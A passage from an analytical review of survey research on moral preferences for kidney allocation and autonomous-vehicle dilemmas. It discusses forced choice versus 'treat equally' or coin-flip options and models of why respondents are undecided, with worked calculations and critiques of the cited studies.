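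Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but when faced with two patients began to treat working hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Two others reconsidered whether dependants should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. In a survey, such a person might choose differently in the next session, and the researcher could not tell a change of mind from a careless click.

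Six of the 20 interviewees lacked confidence in their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. The most evenly divided pair from Study Two shows how missing information can lead to instability. In the original survey, one patient had an elderly dependant, but the interview version gave only the number of dependants. One interviewee imagined a child and reasoned that ten more years of life would let the parent see the child grow up. They chose that patient but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." On another day, they might have imagined an elderly relative and chosen the other patient without changing their values.

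The interviews also show why a fixed way of deciding can look unstable when a model is fitted to it. One person gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. A logit model has a single weight for waiting time, so its estimate for this person would depend on which pairs appeared in a session. Some of the disagreement between session models may come from people like this, whose way of deciding is stable but is not a weighted sum. Another interviewee said that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". That choice would push up a model's estimated weight for years of life, although the person had used them to break a deadlock.

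With 20 interviewees, the counts give only a rough idea of how common these experiences are. An interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may prompt people to reconsider, so opinions could change more often in an interview than in a survey. People may also not know why they chose as they did, so some of the reasons they gave may be guesses.

Flanagan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, suggest a fifth explanation for apparent inconsistency. People may care about the pattern of decisions as well as each case. Suppose someone believes that patients with and without dependants should receive equal shares of the available kidneys. Asked about the same two patients ten times, they might choose each of them five times. Their response stability would be 50%, the lowest possible score, although they applied one principle throughout. The kidney surveys asked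 people to judge each pair separately, so it is unclear how many participants thought this way.

Flanagan and Si also searched the 20 interview transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, self-correction and explicit statements that the choice was difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews. People often hedge and correct themselves in ordinary speech, so that figure probably overstates how many were undecided. Eight people showed signs of indecision on at least two of their three pairs, which is better evidence that they had no clear preference between the patients.

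## What people answer when they may decline to choose

The people interviewed about kidney allocation had to name a patient even when they were undecided. Other researchers have let people decline to choose, by adding a "treat equally" answer to questions about self-driving cars or a coin flip to questions about kidneys. Many people used these options, and the remaining answers differed from those of people who had to choose.

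### Adding "treat equally" to the car dilemmas

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argued that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because its visitors could not choose equal treatment. Asking whether a car should kill the man or the woman assumes that the car should distinguish between them.

In their first study, they asked samples from the United States and Britain that roughly matched each population eight questions about how cars in general should be programmed. Each question covered one factor from the Moral Machine, such as age, gender or the number of victims. After excluding 647 people who failed attention checks, they had 1,129 participants who had to choose which group the car should kill and 1,223 who could instead answer that it should treat the two groups' lives equally.

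When people had to choose, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, even though the samples and questions differed. In the forced choice between women and men, 87.7% of people saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

The same people could produce both figures. Someone may prefer to ignore gender but would rather save women than men, so they save the women when equal treatment isn't an option. Only 2.1% of those offered equal treatment favoured either sex, so about 86% of the forced group probably saved women while preferring an answer they could not give. The forced choice correctly measures which sex people favour if they must favour one, but not whether they want cars to favour one.

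Equal treatment sounds pleasant partly because it does not mention killing. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% chose to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

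In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would decide only by features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other would also consider personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. But they had to accept or reject the personal features together, so someone who wants cars to spare children but finds it offensive to rank people by status would probably reject the second car. This result therefore does not show that nine in ten people want cars to ignore age.

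Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that forced visitors to choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. They argue that the same caution applies to age, gender and status.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) responded in the same issue of the journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agree that how researchers measure these preferences can affect the results, but they defend the forced choice and object to the wording of the alternative.

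Awad and colleagues defend forced choices between complex accidents on the grounds that they measure how much each consideration counts when it competes with others. A person who is asked only about age never has to say whether sparing a child matters more than sparing someone who is crossing legally. Every dilemma also varied at least one other factor, so visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by the traffic signal, for instance, or always kept the car on course. If millions of visitors had done this, the researchers argue, age would have come out as the least important factor. They concede that visitors could not say directly in the dilemmas that age was irrelevant.

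In their reply, Awad and colleagues object to the phrase "treat equally" because a car described that way still kills somebody. It would be just as accurate to say the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They point out that the blunter wording in Bigman and Gray's second study lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

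They also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put it in the middle to value both equally. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, 585,531 people in all.

On the slider, visitors most often favoured saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. They most often chose the middle for gender, fitness, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The dilemmas had also shown only weak preferences on these four factors. The slider and the dilemmas clearly disagreed only on social status, where visitors favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas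 but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suspect that the dilemmas revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are not an independent check on the dilemmas, because each started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the forced choices she had just made, and people often stay close to a suggested starting point. For one factor, only about a third of users moved the slider. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved, but a person can move a slider and still stop too close to where it began. The middle position is also ambiguous, since a visitor might choose it because she wants equal treatment or because she has no opinion.

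### Which premises the two sides reject

The argument against the forced choice can be set out as follows:

1. People who must choose between two groups tend to favour particular groups.
2. If they may also choose equal treatment, most of them do.
3. They choose it because they want equal treatment, not because the answer is worded attractively.
4. Answers from a list that includes equal treatment are better evidence of how people want cars to behave than answers from a list that omits it.
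5. So the Moral Machine does not show that people want cars to favour some people's lives over others'.

Both sides accept that people favour particular groups when they have to choose. Awad and colleagues reject premise 3, the claim that the wording does not explain the appeal of equal treatment. They also reject premise 4, because they think that each method has its own uses and biases and that people who state a policy openly may give the answer that sounds respectable. Their slider data on age also count against premise 2.

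They reply that visitors were free to ignore age, and that if visitors had done so, age would not have had the large effect it did. Bigman and Gray would deny that being free to ignore age made visitors able to express a wish for equality. They call the forced-choice design relatively insensitive to such a wish, and the arithmetic supports them. The young would also be spared in three out of four choices, as in the Moral Machine, if half of the visitors ignored age completely and the other half always spared the young. A large average effect therefore does not rule out that as many as half of the visitors thought age should not count.

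The two sides disagree less about the results than their exchange suggests. Both data sets suggest that people want equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness and social status, and both show that people want to save more lives over fewer. The data sets also match on lawfulness once the third option mentions killing, so the main remaining dispute is about age.

Awad and colleagues offer two explanations for why the methods give different results. Each method may measure a different part of one stable set of preferences, or people's preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. The gender answers fit the first explanation, since one ranking accounts for both the forced and the free choices. The age answers are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how a survey describes equal treatment.

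### A rule, a verdict and an abstention

A person who answers "treat men and women equally" gives the machine a rule that gender must not count in any accident. Someone who answers "hit the man" decides only one case, and someone who answers "I would rather not say" gives neither a rule nor a decision. The equal-treatment answer counts as indecision in the sense defined earlier because it favours neither side, but the person who picks it may be certain of it.

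The difference between answering "ignore gender" and abstaining affects what an engineer can do with the answer. In a logit model, the rule "ignore gender" means the weight on gender is exactly zero. As Bigman and Gray point out, a car can also follow the rule by not detecting gender. An engineer can't infer the weight from an abstention, because someone who abstains may think gender is irrelevant, or may think it matters but be unable to bring herself to choose.

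A rule of this kind is also incomplete. If gender has no weight, a man and a woman who are alike in every other respect have equal utilities. The car will still hit one of them, but picking the highest score doesn't determine which.

People who want cars to alternate between killing men and women cannot express that wish by judging a single case, because it depends on what happened in the previous accident. The same is true of a wish to give two kinds of patient equal shares of the kidneys. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from pairwise comparisons, even if the researcher already knows that people may hold them. Visitors to the Moral Machine could follow a rule of always staying on course in every dilemma, but not a rule of alternation.

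### What "equal" can mean

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who ask for equal treatment want impartiality. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration, here the victims' personal characteristics, does not influence it. Impartiality excludes some reasons for a choice but does not determine the choice, so the car also needs a decision rule.

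A car could choose impartially by staying on course, choosing at random, alternating or always swerving right, but not all of these rules give people an equal chance of survival. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. Staying on course kills the woman because of where she is standing, regardless of her gender, but only a random choice would give her and the man the same chance of survival.

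Giving everyone an equal chance can lead to more deaths when the groups differ in size. If the car must hit either one person or three, a random choice kills three people half of the time. Paulo and colleagues also describe a car that will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves towards one of them. Staying on course is impartial but kills both, and a random choice among all three paths could also kill both. They suggest combining rules, for example by first ruling out the path on which both die and then choosing at random between the other two.

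In a test of which rules people prefer, 102 participants answered nine questions each. The questions covered age (a child or an elderly person), status (a doctor or a homeless person) and gender. Each question also offered an impartial third option, which was either to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time overall. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by choosing at random (67%) and alternating (61%).

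The researchers conclude that inaction is the most attractive way to make a car impartial. But some people may choose inaction because they think steering a car into a person is worse than letting it stay on course, whether or not they care about impartiality. The lower figures for random choice and alternation are therefore better evidence of a wish for impartiality.

The kind of victim mattered more than the decision rule. The table compares the new results with the earlier ones.

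| Factor | "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first study) | "Without considering personal features" (second study) | A specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | Most common slider position (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Social status | Most common answer | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favour the young |

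Support for impartiality on gender persisted under every wording of the question, including one in which all the answers mentioned killing. Awad and colleagues' objection therefore cannot explain the gender result. Support for impartiality on age fell from about three in four to two in five as the third option became more specific. Paulo and colleagues report that the remaining 59% in their study preferred to save the young.

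Part of this fall may come from differences between the samples, and the newest one was small. The options are also not interchangeable, since a person can sincerely want cars to ignore age and still dislike a car that kills a child every second time. But a car has to do something specific, so answers about specific rules are more useful to its designers than approval of equality in general. On current evidence, forced-choice surveys overstate how much people want cars to consider gender and status, but it is unclear whether they do so for age.

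### Choosing at random when the money is real

A person who asks for a random choice may be avoiding responsibility, or may think chance is the right way to decide. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tried to separate these motives in a German laboratory. Students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to either choose whether one other participant or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal chances.

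| Decision | Hypothetical losses (52 people) | Real losses (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One person loses | 55.8% | 48% |
| The computer chooses at random | 34.6% | 46% |
| Two people lose (the remainder) | 9.6% | 6% |

Many people chose to randomise even though one outcome harmed fewer people. They did so at least as often when the losses were real (46%) as when they were imaginary (34.6%), so the preference is not limited to imaginary cases. The groups were so small that the increase could easily be due to chance.

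The deciders knew they would learn who had lost the money whatever they chose, so they could not use the computer to avoid finding out. In a follow-up, 72 other students divided 100 points among the three decisions according to how moral they found them. Half gave the most points to randomising, and 45.8% gave the most to the choice that harmed only one person. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that people randomise for moral reasons and not to avoid a decision. The ratings show that many people regard randomising as morally good, but the raters were not the deciders. A decider can also approve of randomising and still be relieved not to choose.

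### A coin flip for the kidney

McElfresh and colleagues tested how adding a coin-flip option to a survey affects the votes for the other options. They asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Both groups read in the instructions that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

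The majority patient in each pair was the one with more votes, and this was the same patient in both groups on all 15 questions. The group that could choose the coin cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for the others and 275 (about 30%) for the coin. The group without the coin cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for the others.

Anyone comparing the groups must decide what a coin vote means. They could drop these votes, as if those people had not answered, or count each as half a vote for each patient, as if the person were indifferent and would have guessed if forced to choose.

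| Reading | Votes for majority patients | Votes for the others | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, no coin offered | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin offered, coin votes dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin offered, coin votes split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Neither reading reproduces the forced result. Dropping the coin votes makes the majority look too large, and splitting them makes it look too small. To match the forced share, a fraction x of the 275 coin votes would have to go to the majority patients:

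(581 + 275x) / 930 = 0.834, so x ≈ 0.71

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who chose the coin would have favoured the majority patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. That is a weaker preference than among people who named a patient when the coin was available, 89% of whom favoured the majority patient. Dropping the coin-choosers' votes removes the people with the weaker preference, and splitting them evenly between the patients ignores that preference.

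McElfresh and colleagues rejected both readings at p < 0.01. The test appears to treat all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15. If some people repeatedly favoured minority patients, chance could produce differences of this size more often than the test implies. Everyone also saw the questions in the same order, so how often people used the coin may depend partly on when a question came up.

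The forced share converts to a utility gap of 1.6 between majority and minority patients, the dropped votes to 2.1 and the split votes to 1.2. A model fitted to the same survey could therefore make people's preferences look about 70% stronger with the votes dropped than with them split.

Letting people decline to choose would not have changed the winner on any of the 15 questions McElfresh and colleagues asked, if the kidney always went to the patient with more votes. They show how it could change the result with an invented vote, in which X wins by ten to six when everyone must choose, but Y leads by five to four when seven people are undecided. In the actual responses, the option to flip a coin got more votes than either patient on one question and tied with the majority patient on another.

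| Question | Forced: majority / minority | Coin offered: majority / minority / coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 / 6 | 22 / 5 / 35 |
| 13 | 55 / 5 | 29 / 4 / 29 |
| 6 | 57 / 3 | 55 / 0 / 7 |
| 4 | 42 / 18 | 40 / 13 / 9 |
| 11 | 43 / 17 | 41 / 12 / 9 |

On question 10, nine in ten people chose the same patient when forced to choose, but more than half chose a coin flip when it was offered. The same calculation as before suggests that nearly all of those who chose the coin would have picked the majority patient if forced. They apparently thought one patient had the better claim, but did not think that this advantage should decide who lived.

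Questions 4 and 11 show the opposite pattern. The forced group was much more divided, yet few people used the coin, so most of the disagreement was between people who had a preference. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the size of the forced minority and the number of coin votes is almost exactly zero. (This calculation uses 26 coin votes for the first question because the printed figure of 2 does not fit the paper's totals.) A researcher with only the forced answers could not have predicted which questions people would rather leave to chance.

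McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. They report that participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but that most preferred a coin flip when they could have one. An algorithm that followed the forced choices would always give the kidney to the lighter drinker, while one that followed the freer answers would give both patients an even chance. The researchers suggest that forced-choice surveys may be biased against people who drink more than average.

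Choosing a coin flip is only one way to decline, and it still commits the respondent to a lottery. A choice between kidney patients has no equivalent of letting a car stay on its course, and the survey had no answer for people who wanted a doctor to decide or needed to know more. Some people may have chosen the coin flip as the closest available answer, and others may have picked a patient because they disliked lotteries. The 30% of answers that favoured a coin flip may therefore be higher or lower than the share of people who would have declined in some other way.

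Replacing respondents with language models would lose much of this information. Dickerson and colleagues gave models released in 2024 and 2025 kidney dilemmas with the option to flip a coin. The models rarely chose the coin, whereas people often did. Training the models on a small set of human decisions made them choose it more often, but they still did not closely match people's indecision. Newer models may behave differently.

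## Reasons for indecision and models of each

People who asked for a coin flip in the kidney survey did not say why. They may have judged the two patients equally good candidates or found no way to compare them. They may also have thought one had a slightly better claim, but that so small a difference should not decide who lived. Anyone who builds a model from such answers needs to know the reason, because people with different reasons would answer other questions differently.

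### Equal, incomparable or on a par

Someone with no preference between two options may be indifferent, judging them equally good, or may find them incomparable, judging them neither equal nor one better than the other. Philosophers separate the two cases with the small-improvement test. Suppose Maria has no preference between a 30-year-old patient without children and a 50-year-old patient with two children, and each patient has four drinks a day. A researcher then lowers the younger patient's drinking to three a day. If Maria judged the original patients equal and counts drinking against a patient, she should now prefer the younger one. If she still has no preference, she did not judge the original patients equal.

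Some philosophers would call the two patients incomparable. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In one of her examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the greater artist, but they are not equal, because a slightly better Mozart would still not clearly be greater than Michelangelo.

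Chang uses a chain of small steps to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable. Mozart is clearly greater than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, ending with Michelangelo. If one small step can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series. *Parity and Comparability* explains that Chang must also rule out a third possibility, that "better" is vague and it is unclear which of the usual relations holds.

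The chain is the disputed part. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them eventually does. A series of small steps might destroy comparability in the same way.

This dispute matters little for a kidney survey, because the small-improvement test cannot distinguish patients who are on a par from patients who are incomparable. In both cases, a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice.

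### A coin flip over one drink

The small-improvement test concerns what people judge to be better, but a survey records what they choose. The two can differ if someone has a threshold and names a patient only when the difference between patients is large enough. She can rank every patient and still ask for a coin flip after a small improvement to one option.

A researcher can tell a threshold from incomparability by also pairing the improved patient with the original version of the same patient. Call the original patients X and Y. Ignoring noise, the answers would be:

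| Pair | Indifference | Incomparability or parity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Coin | Coin | Coin |
| Improved X and Y | Improved X | Coin | Coin |
| Improved X and X | Improved X | Improved X | Coin |

The two patients in McElfresh and colleagues' example, who have three and four drinks a week, belong in the last row. When forced to choose, most people favoured the lighter drinker, so they apparently saw one drink fewer as an improvement. Yet most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Incomparability cannot explain this, because the patients differ on only one feature and one is better on it. Indifference does not fit well either, since people who judge two patients equal have no reason to agree on which to pick. The best explanation is a threshold that the one-drink difference does not reach, though some respondents may think drinking is irrelevant and use it only to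 break a tie when they have to answer.

Conflict between features cannot be the main reason for using the coin in that survey either. Dickerson and colleagues reused 14 of its pairs, and in nine of them the patients differ on only one of the three features, yet on every question some people chose the coin.

A threshold also produces a pattern that indifference does not. A person may want to flip a coin between a patient who has three drinks and one who has four, between four and five, and so on up to nine and ten, but still give the kidney to the patient who has three drinks over the one who has ten. If the person were indifferent within each of these pairs, they would also be indifferent between three drinks and ten. With a threshold, each one-drink difference can be too small to decide the choice while the seven-drink difference is large enough.

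### Reluctance to play God

Some people may prefer a coin flip because they do not want to decide who lives. Gangemi and Mancini (2013), in *Moral choices*, ran two preliminary studies with Switch, the trolley problem about diverting a runaway car. Participants who preferred to do nothing said they did not want to interfere with the "natural order". In the second study, details that reduced the decision-maker's autonomy, such as the presence of an authority, made participants more inclined to leave the car on its course. Gangemi and Mancini attribute both results to a principle they call "Do not play God".

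*Do not play God*, a later experiment on guilt, extends the idea to decisions made for others. Participants with a larger increase in guilt about breaking a moral rule were more likely to accept 30:70 offers, although they judged fairness no differently. The proposed explanation is that the "do not play God" principle stopped them from acting on what they thought was fair.

This reason does not transfer directly to kidneys, because no patient gets a kidney unless someone allocates it. A coin flip is the closest equivalent to standing back, because it leaves the choice of patient to chance. McElfresh and colleagues mention this motive, but they calculate all their scores from the patients' features and a threshold, so a person who always dislikes deciding would appear to have a high threshold.

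An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling half of the respondents that their answer will decide the case and the other half that a hospital committee will make the final decision. If responsibility matters, the two groups should use the coin at different rates. The formulas give no reason to expect a difference, because both groups judge the same patients.

### Five formulas

McElfresh and colleagues model an undecided person as someone who scores each of the three answers. In the table, u(A) and u(B) are the patients' utilities, the gap is the absolute difference between them, and λ (lambda) is the person's threshold. The formula for B's score is the formula for A's with the patients swapped.

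| Model | When the person wants a coin | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients are close in utility | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Max-δ | The patients are far apart in utility | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × gap − λ |
| Min-U | Both patients are poor candidates | u(A) | λ |
| Max-U | Both patients are good candidates | u(A) | 2 × lower utility − λ |
| Dom | Neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

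Min-δ is the usual account of indecision and matches the threshold described above. McElfresh and colleagues connect it to Chang's parity, but under Min-δ a person is undecided because two utilities are close on one scale, whereas Chang argues that some pairs do not fit on such a scale. Max-δ is the reverse of Min-δ. The researchers included it for completeness, since it seems odd to hesitate because one patient is clearly better.

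The other three models draw on studies of everyday choices. Min-U is based on Mochon's finding that shoppers decline to choose when they like none of the products enough. Max-U draws on Luce's work on people who avoid choosing between two highly valued options because giving one up is painful. Dom follows Tversky and Shafir, who found that people struggle to decide when each option is better in some way.

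Scores become probabilities through an extension of the logit model from two answers to three:

P(coin) = e^S(coin) / [e^S(coin) + e^S(A) + e^S(B)]

S is the score of each answer. Suppose the utilities of A and B are 1.0 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. Under Min-δ, the scores are 0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0.5 for the coin. Raising e to these powers gives 1.49, 0.67 and 1.65, which add up to 3.81. The chance of a coin flip is therefore 1.65 / 3.81, or 43%. The chance of choosing A is 39% and of choosing B 18%.

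Under Max-U, the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. Raising e to each score gives 2.72, 1.82 and 2.01, so the chance of a coin flip is 31%. If both utilities rise by 2, the gap between them stays the same, so Min-δ still gives 43%, but Max-U now gives 77%.

| Utilities of A and B | Min-δ | Max-δ | Min-U | Max-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 43% | 38% | 27% | 31% |
| 3.0 and 2.6 | 43% | 38% | 5% | 77% |
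| −1.0 and −1.4 | 43% | 38% | 73% | 6% |
| 3.0 and 1.0 | 18% | 81% | 7% | 16% |

A researcher therefore needs pairs with similar gaps at different levels of utility, as well as pairs with different gaps, to find out which model describes a person. Someone who studied only differences between patients could not tell the first three rows apart.

McElfresh and colleagues' formula for Max-U does not quite match their description of it. They describe a person who wants to flip a coin whenever both utilities exceed the threshold. With utilities of 1.0 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, that person would want the coin, but without noise the formula selects patient A, whose score of 1.0 is higher than the coin's 0.7. A proof in their appendix uses different scores, which match the description and would give coin rates of 43% and 85% in the first two rows, instead of 31% and 77%. If they fitted the formula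 in the main text, the Max-U results are evidence for a slightly different rule from the one they describe.

Dom compares the patients feature by feature, so it needs a separate example. In the worked example of the logit model, Patient A leads by 1.0 on age and trails by 0.2 on drinking and 0.3 on children. A's smallest advantage is therefore −0.3, and B's is −1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a coin flip is 60% under Dom, compared with 42% under Min-δ.

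Dom depends only on the feature on which a patient compares worst, so it makes odd predictions when patients tie on a feature. Suppose one patient is 30, the other is 70, and they are otherwise identical. The younger patient's smallest advantage is zero, because the two tie on drinking and children. Dom gives a 59% chance of a coin flip despite the 40-year difference, while Min-δ gives 18%. A lower threshold would reduce Dom's probability, but it would also make a coin flip less likely when the features really conflict.

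McElfresh and colleagues assume that everyone has a utility for every patient and that other considerations sometimes stop them from acting on it, so none of the five models describes a person with no ranking. The assumption fits the example of the two drinkers, where people apparently had a ranking but did not want to use it. It fits incomparability less well, because an incomparable pair has no correct difference in utility for a model to estimate.

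### Forced answers from undecided people

The same scores can describe people who would like to flip a coin but have to name a patient. McElfresh and colleagues suppose that such a person begins as if the coin were available. If she arrives at a patient, she names that patient. If she arrives at the coin, she does one of two things. With probability q she tries again until she arrives at a patient, and otherwise she picks either patient at random. It follows that:

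P(forced to choose, picks A) = q × P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] + (1 − q) × [P(A) + ½ P(coin)]

In the Min-δ example, the person chose A 39% of the time, B 18% and the coin 43%. If forced to choose between A and B, someone who always tries again would pick A 69% of the time, while someone who always guesses would pick it 61%.

The main text and the appendix both describe q as the chance of trying again, but the equation printed in both swaps q and 1 − q, which makes q the chance of guessing. Working through the steps confirms the mismatch. The error should not affect how well the models fit, because the researchers searched the whole range of q from 0 to 1. It does affect how an estimated q is interpreted, since a value of 0.8 would mean mostly trying again according to the text but mostly guessing according to the equation.

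The two ways of counting coin votes in the first survey are the extremes of this model. Dropping the coin votes assumes that undecided people always try again, and splitting them evenly assumes that they always guess. The forced group's result lay between the two. If all the votes are treated as one person's, that result corresponds to a q of about 0.54, which would mean that undecided people tried again slightly more often than they guessed.

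People would have to try again more often than that to produce the result in the example of the two drinkers. Suppose a person follows Min-δ with a utility gap of 2 between the patients and a threshold of 5. She will ask for a coin flip 95% of the time. If she always tries again when forced to choose, she will pick the lighter drinker 98% of the time, which is similar to what McElfresh and colleagues report. If she guesses instead, she will do so only 52% of the time.

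Forced answers reveal little about a person's threshold. If people always try again, the coin's score has no effect on which patient they name, so any threshold fits their answers equally well. If they sometimes guess, guessing makes their answers more evenly divided, but so do weaker preferences.

### Which models fit people best

For their second study, McElfresh and colleagues recruited two new groups and kept 132 people in each after attention checks. Everyone judged 40 random pairs of patients, who were aged 25 to 70 and had up to two dependants and one to five drinks. One group could choose a coin flip, while the other saw the same sequences of pairs and had to choose a patient. The researchers removed 26 people in the first group who never chose the coin flip, which left 106.

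They fitted each model to a random half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they also fitted an ordinary logit model, a model that answers at random and a small neural network. The table shows how many people each model fitted best. It also shows the typical probability each model assigned to people's actual answers in the test half, converted from the median log-likelihood. Random guessing would score 33% with three possible answers and 50% with two.

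| Model | Coin offered: best for | Coin offered: typical probability | Forced: best for | Forced: typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 people | 43% | 26 people | 63% |
| Max-δ | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Min-U | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Max-U | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Dom | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Random | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

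No single model suited everyone, but Min-δ and Max-U were the most successful of the five in the group with the coin. This suggests that some people hesitate when the patients are closely matched and others when both are good candidates. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be undecided for reasons other than two options being nearly equal.

The neural network was the best model for 30 people in this group, but for the typical person it did slightly worse than blind guessing. It typically assigned the training answers a probability of 96%, so it had largely memorised them. According to the main text, the researchers ranked the models by their fit to the training answers, but according to a caption, they used the test answers. The caption must be right, because the neural network would have come first for nearly everyone in a ranking by training fit.

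Twenty training answers per person are very few for estimating three weights and a threshold, especially for people who seldom used the coin. If someone chose it once in 40 questions, there is an even chance that this answer fell in the test half, leaving the model no example of indecision to learn from. The rankings are also fragile, because they depend on only 20 test answers per person. If two models differ only in the chance they give one surprising answer, 20% against 10%, their average log-likelihoods will differ by 0.035, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the medians for Max-U and Min-δ.

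Max-δ was the best model for 11 people in the group with the coin, compared with about 13 expected if all eight models had been equally good and luck had determined the winner. So there is little evidence that many people want a coin because one patient is a much better candidate than the other. A few may, perhaps because they think that a 70-year-old heavy drinker also deserves a chance.

McElfresh and colleagues were surprised by how well Max-δ fitted the forced answers, but the formulas may explain it. If undecided people try again until they choose a patient, the coin's score no longer affects the predictions. Min-δ and Max-δ differ only in that score, so they then make identical predictions. This is consistent with their typical probabilities in the forced group, which are the same. Max-δ's good fit there is therefore not evidence about what makes people want a coin.

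The same explanation applies to another puzzling result. Max-U did well in the group with the coin and poorly in the forced group, and the researchers wondered whether people follow it only when they are allowed to decline. Without the coin's score, Max-U is the logit model, and in the forced group it fitted about as well as the logit model did. People could be following Max-U in both groups, but the forced answers would not distinguish it from the logit model.

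The formulas also raise doubts about the claim that Min-δ and Max-δ describe forced answers better than the ordinary logit model. Both models use u(A) − u(B) as the score for A and u(B) − u(A) as the score for B, so the two scores differ by twice the utility gap, while in the logit model they differ by the gap itself. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better patient in the logit model, but 88% in Min-δ and Max-δ if the person tries again.

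This would not matter if the weights could take any value, because a logit model with doubled weights makes the same predictions. But the researchers searched only for weights between −1 and 1. People with strong preferences may have needed larger weights than the logit model could take. If so, Min-δ and Max-δ fitted better because they allowed stronger preferences, rather than because they described indecision better. Refitting the logit model with weights between −2 and 2 would be an easy check.

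### One model for a group

A hospital would need a model for a group, whose members may hesitate for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues tried several group models. One uses the individual model of a participant chosen at random. Another combines two submodels, each with its own weights, threshold and reason for indecision.

The researchers tested these models on two tasks. In one, 20 people represented everybody affected, and the researchers predicted further answers from the same 20. When the coin was available, a blend of two submodels and a single Max-U model did equally well, each assigning an average probability of 42% to the answers people gave. The neural network assigned them 21%, again because it had too little data.

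In the other task, the researchers trained the models on half of the answers from 100 people and predicted all the remaining answers, including those of people the models had never seen. The neural network did best, at 46%. A single Min-δ model reached 42%, about the same as the blend, and picking a participant at random reached 39%. Blending different reasons for indecision therefore did not clearly improve the predictions, although the reasons seemed to vary from person to person. The researchers may have had too few answers from each person to estimate the different reasons well enough for blending to help.

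### Uncertainty in a machine

A machine could also be undecided because the people it represents disagree. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) proposes a way to give a machine this kind of moral uncertainty. It starts from the philosopher William MacAskill's framework for people who do not know which moral theory is right. Such a person scores an action under each theory, multiplies each score by her confidence in that theory, and adds the results.

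Martinho and colleagues replace the theories with groups of people who share similar preferences, and confidence with each group's share of the population:

V(action) = P(1) × V₁(action) + P(2) × V₂(action) + …

P(1) is the first group's share and V₁ is the utility its members give to the action. A latent class model estimates both from people's choices. It assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights, and finds the groups that best explain the choices, without group membership being specified in advance.

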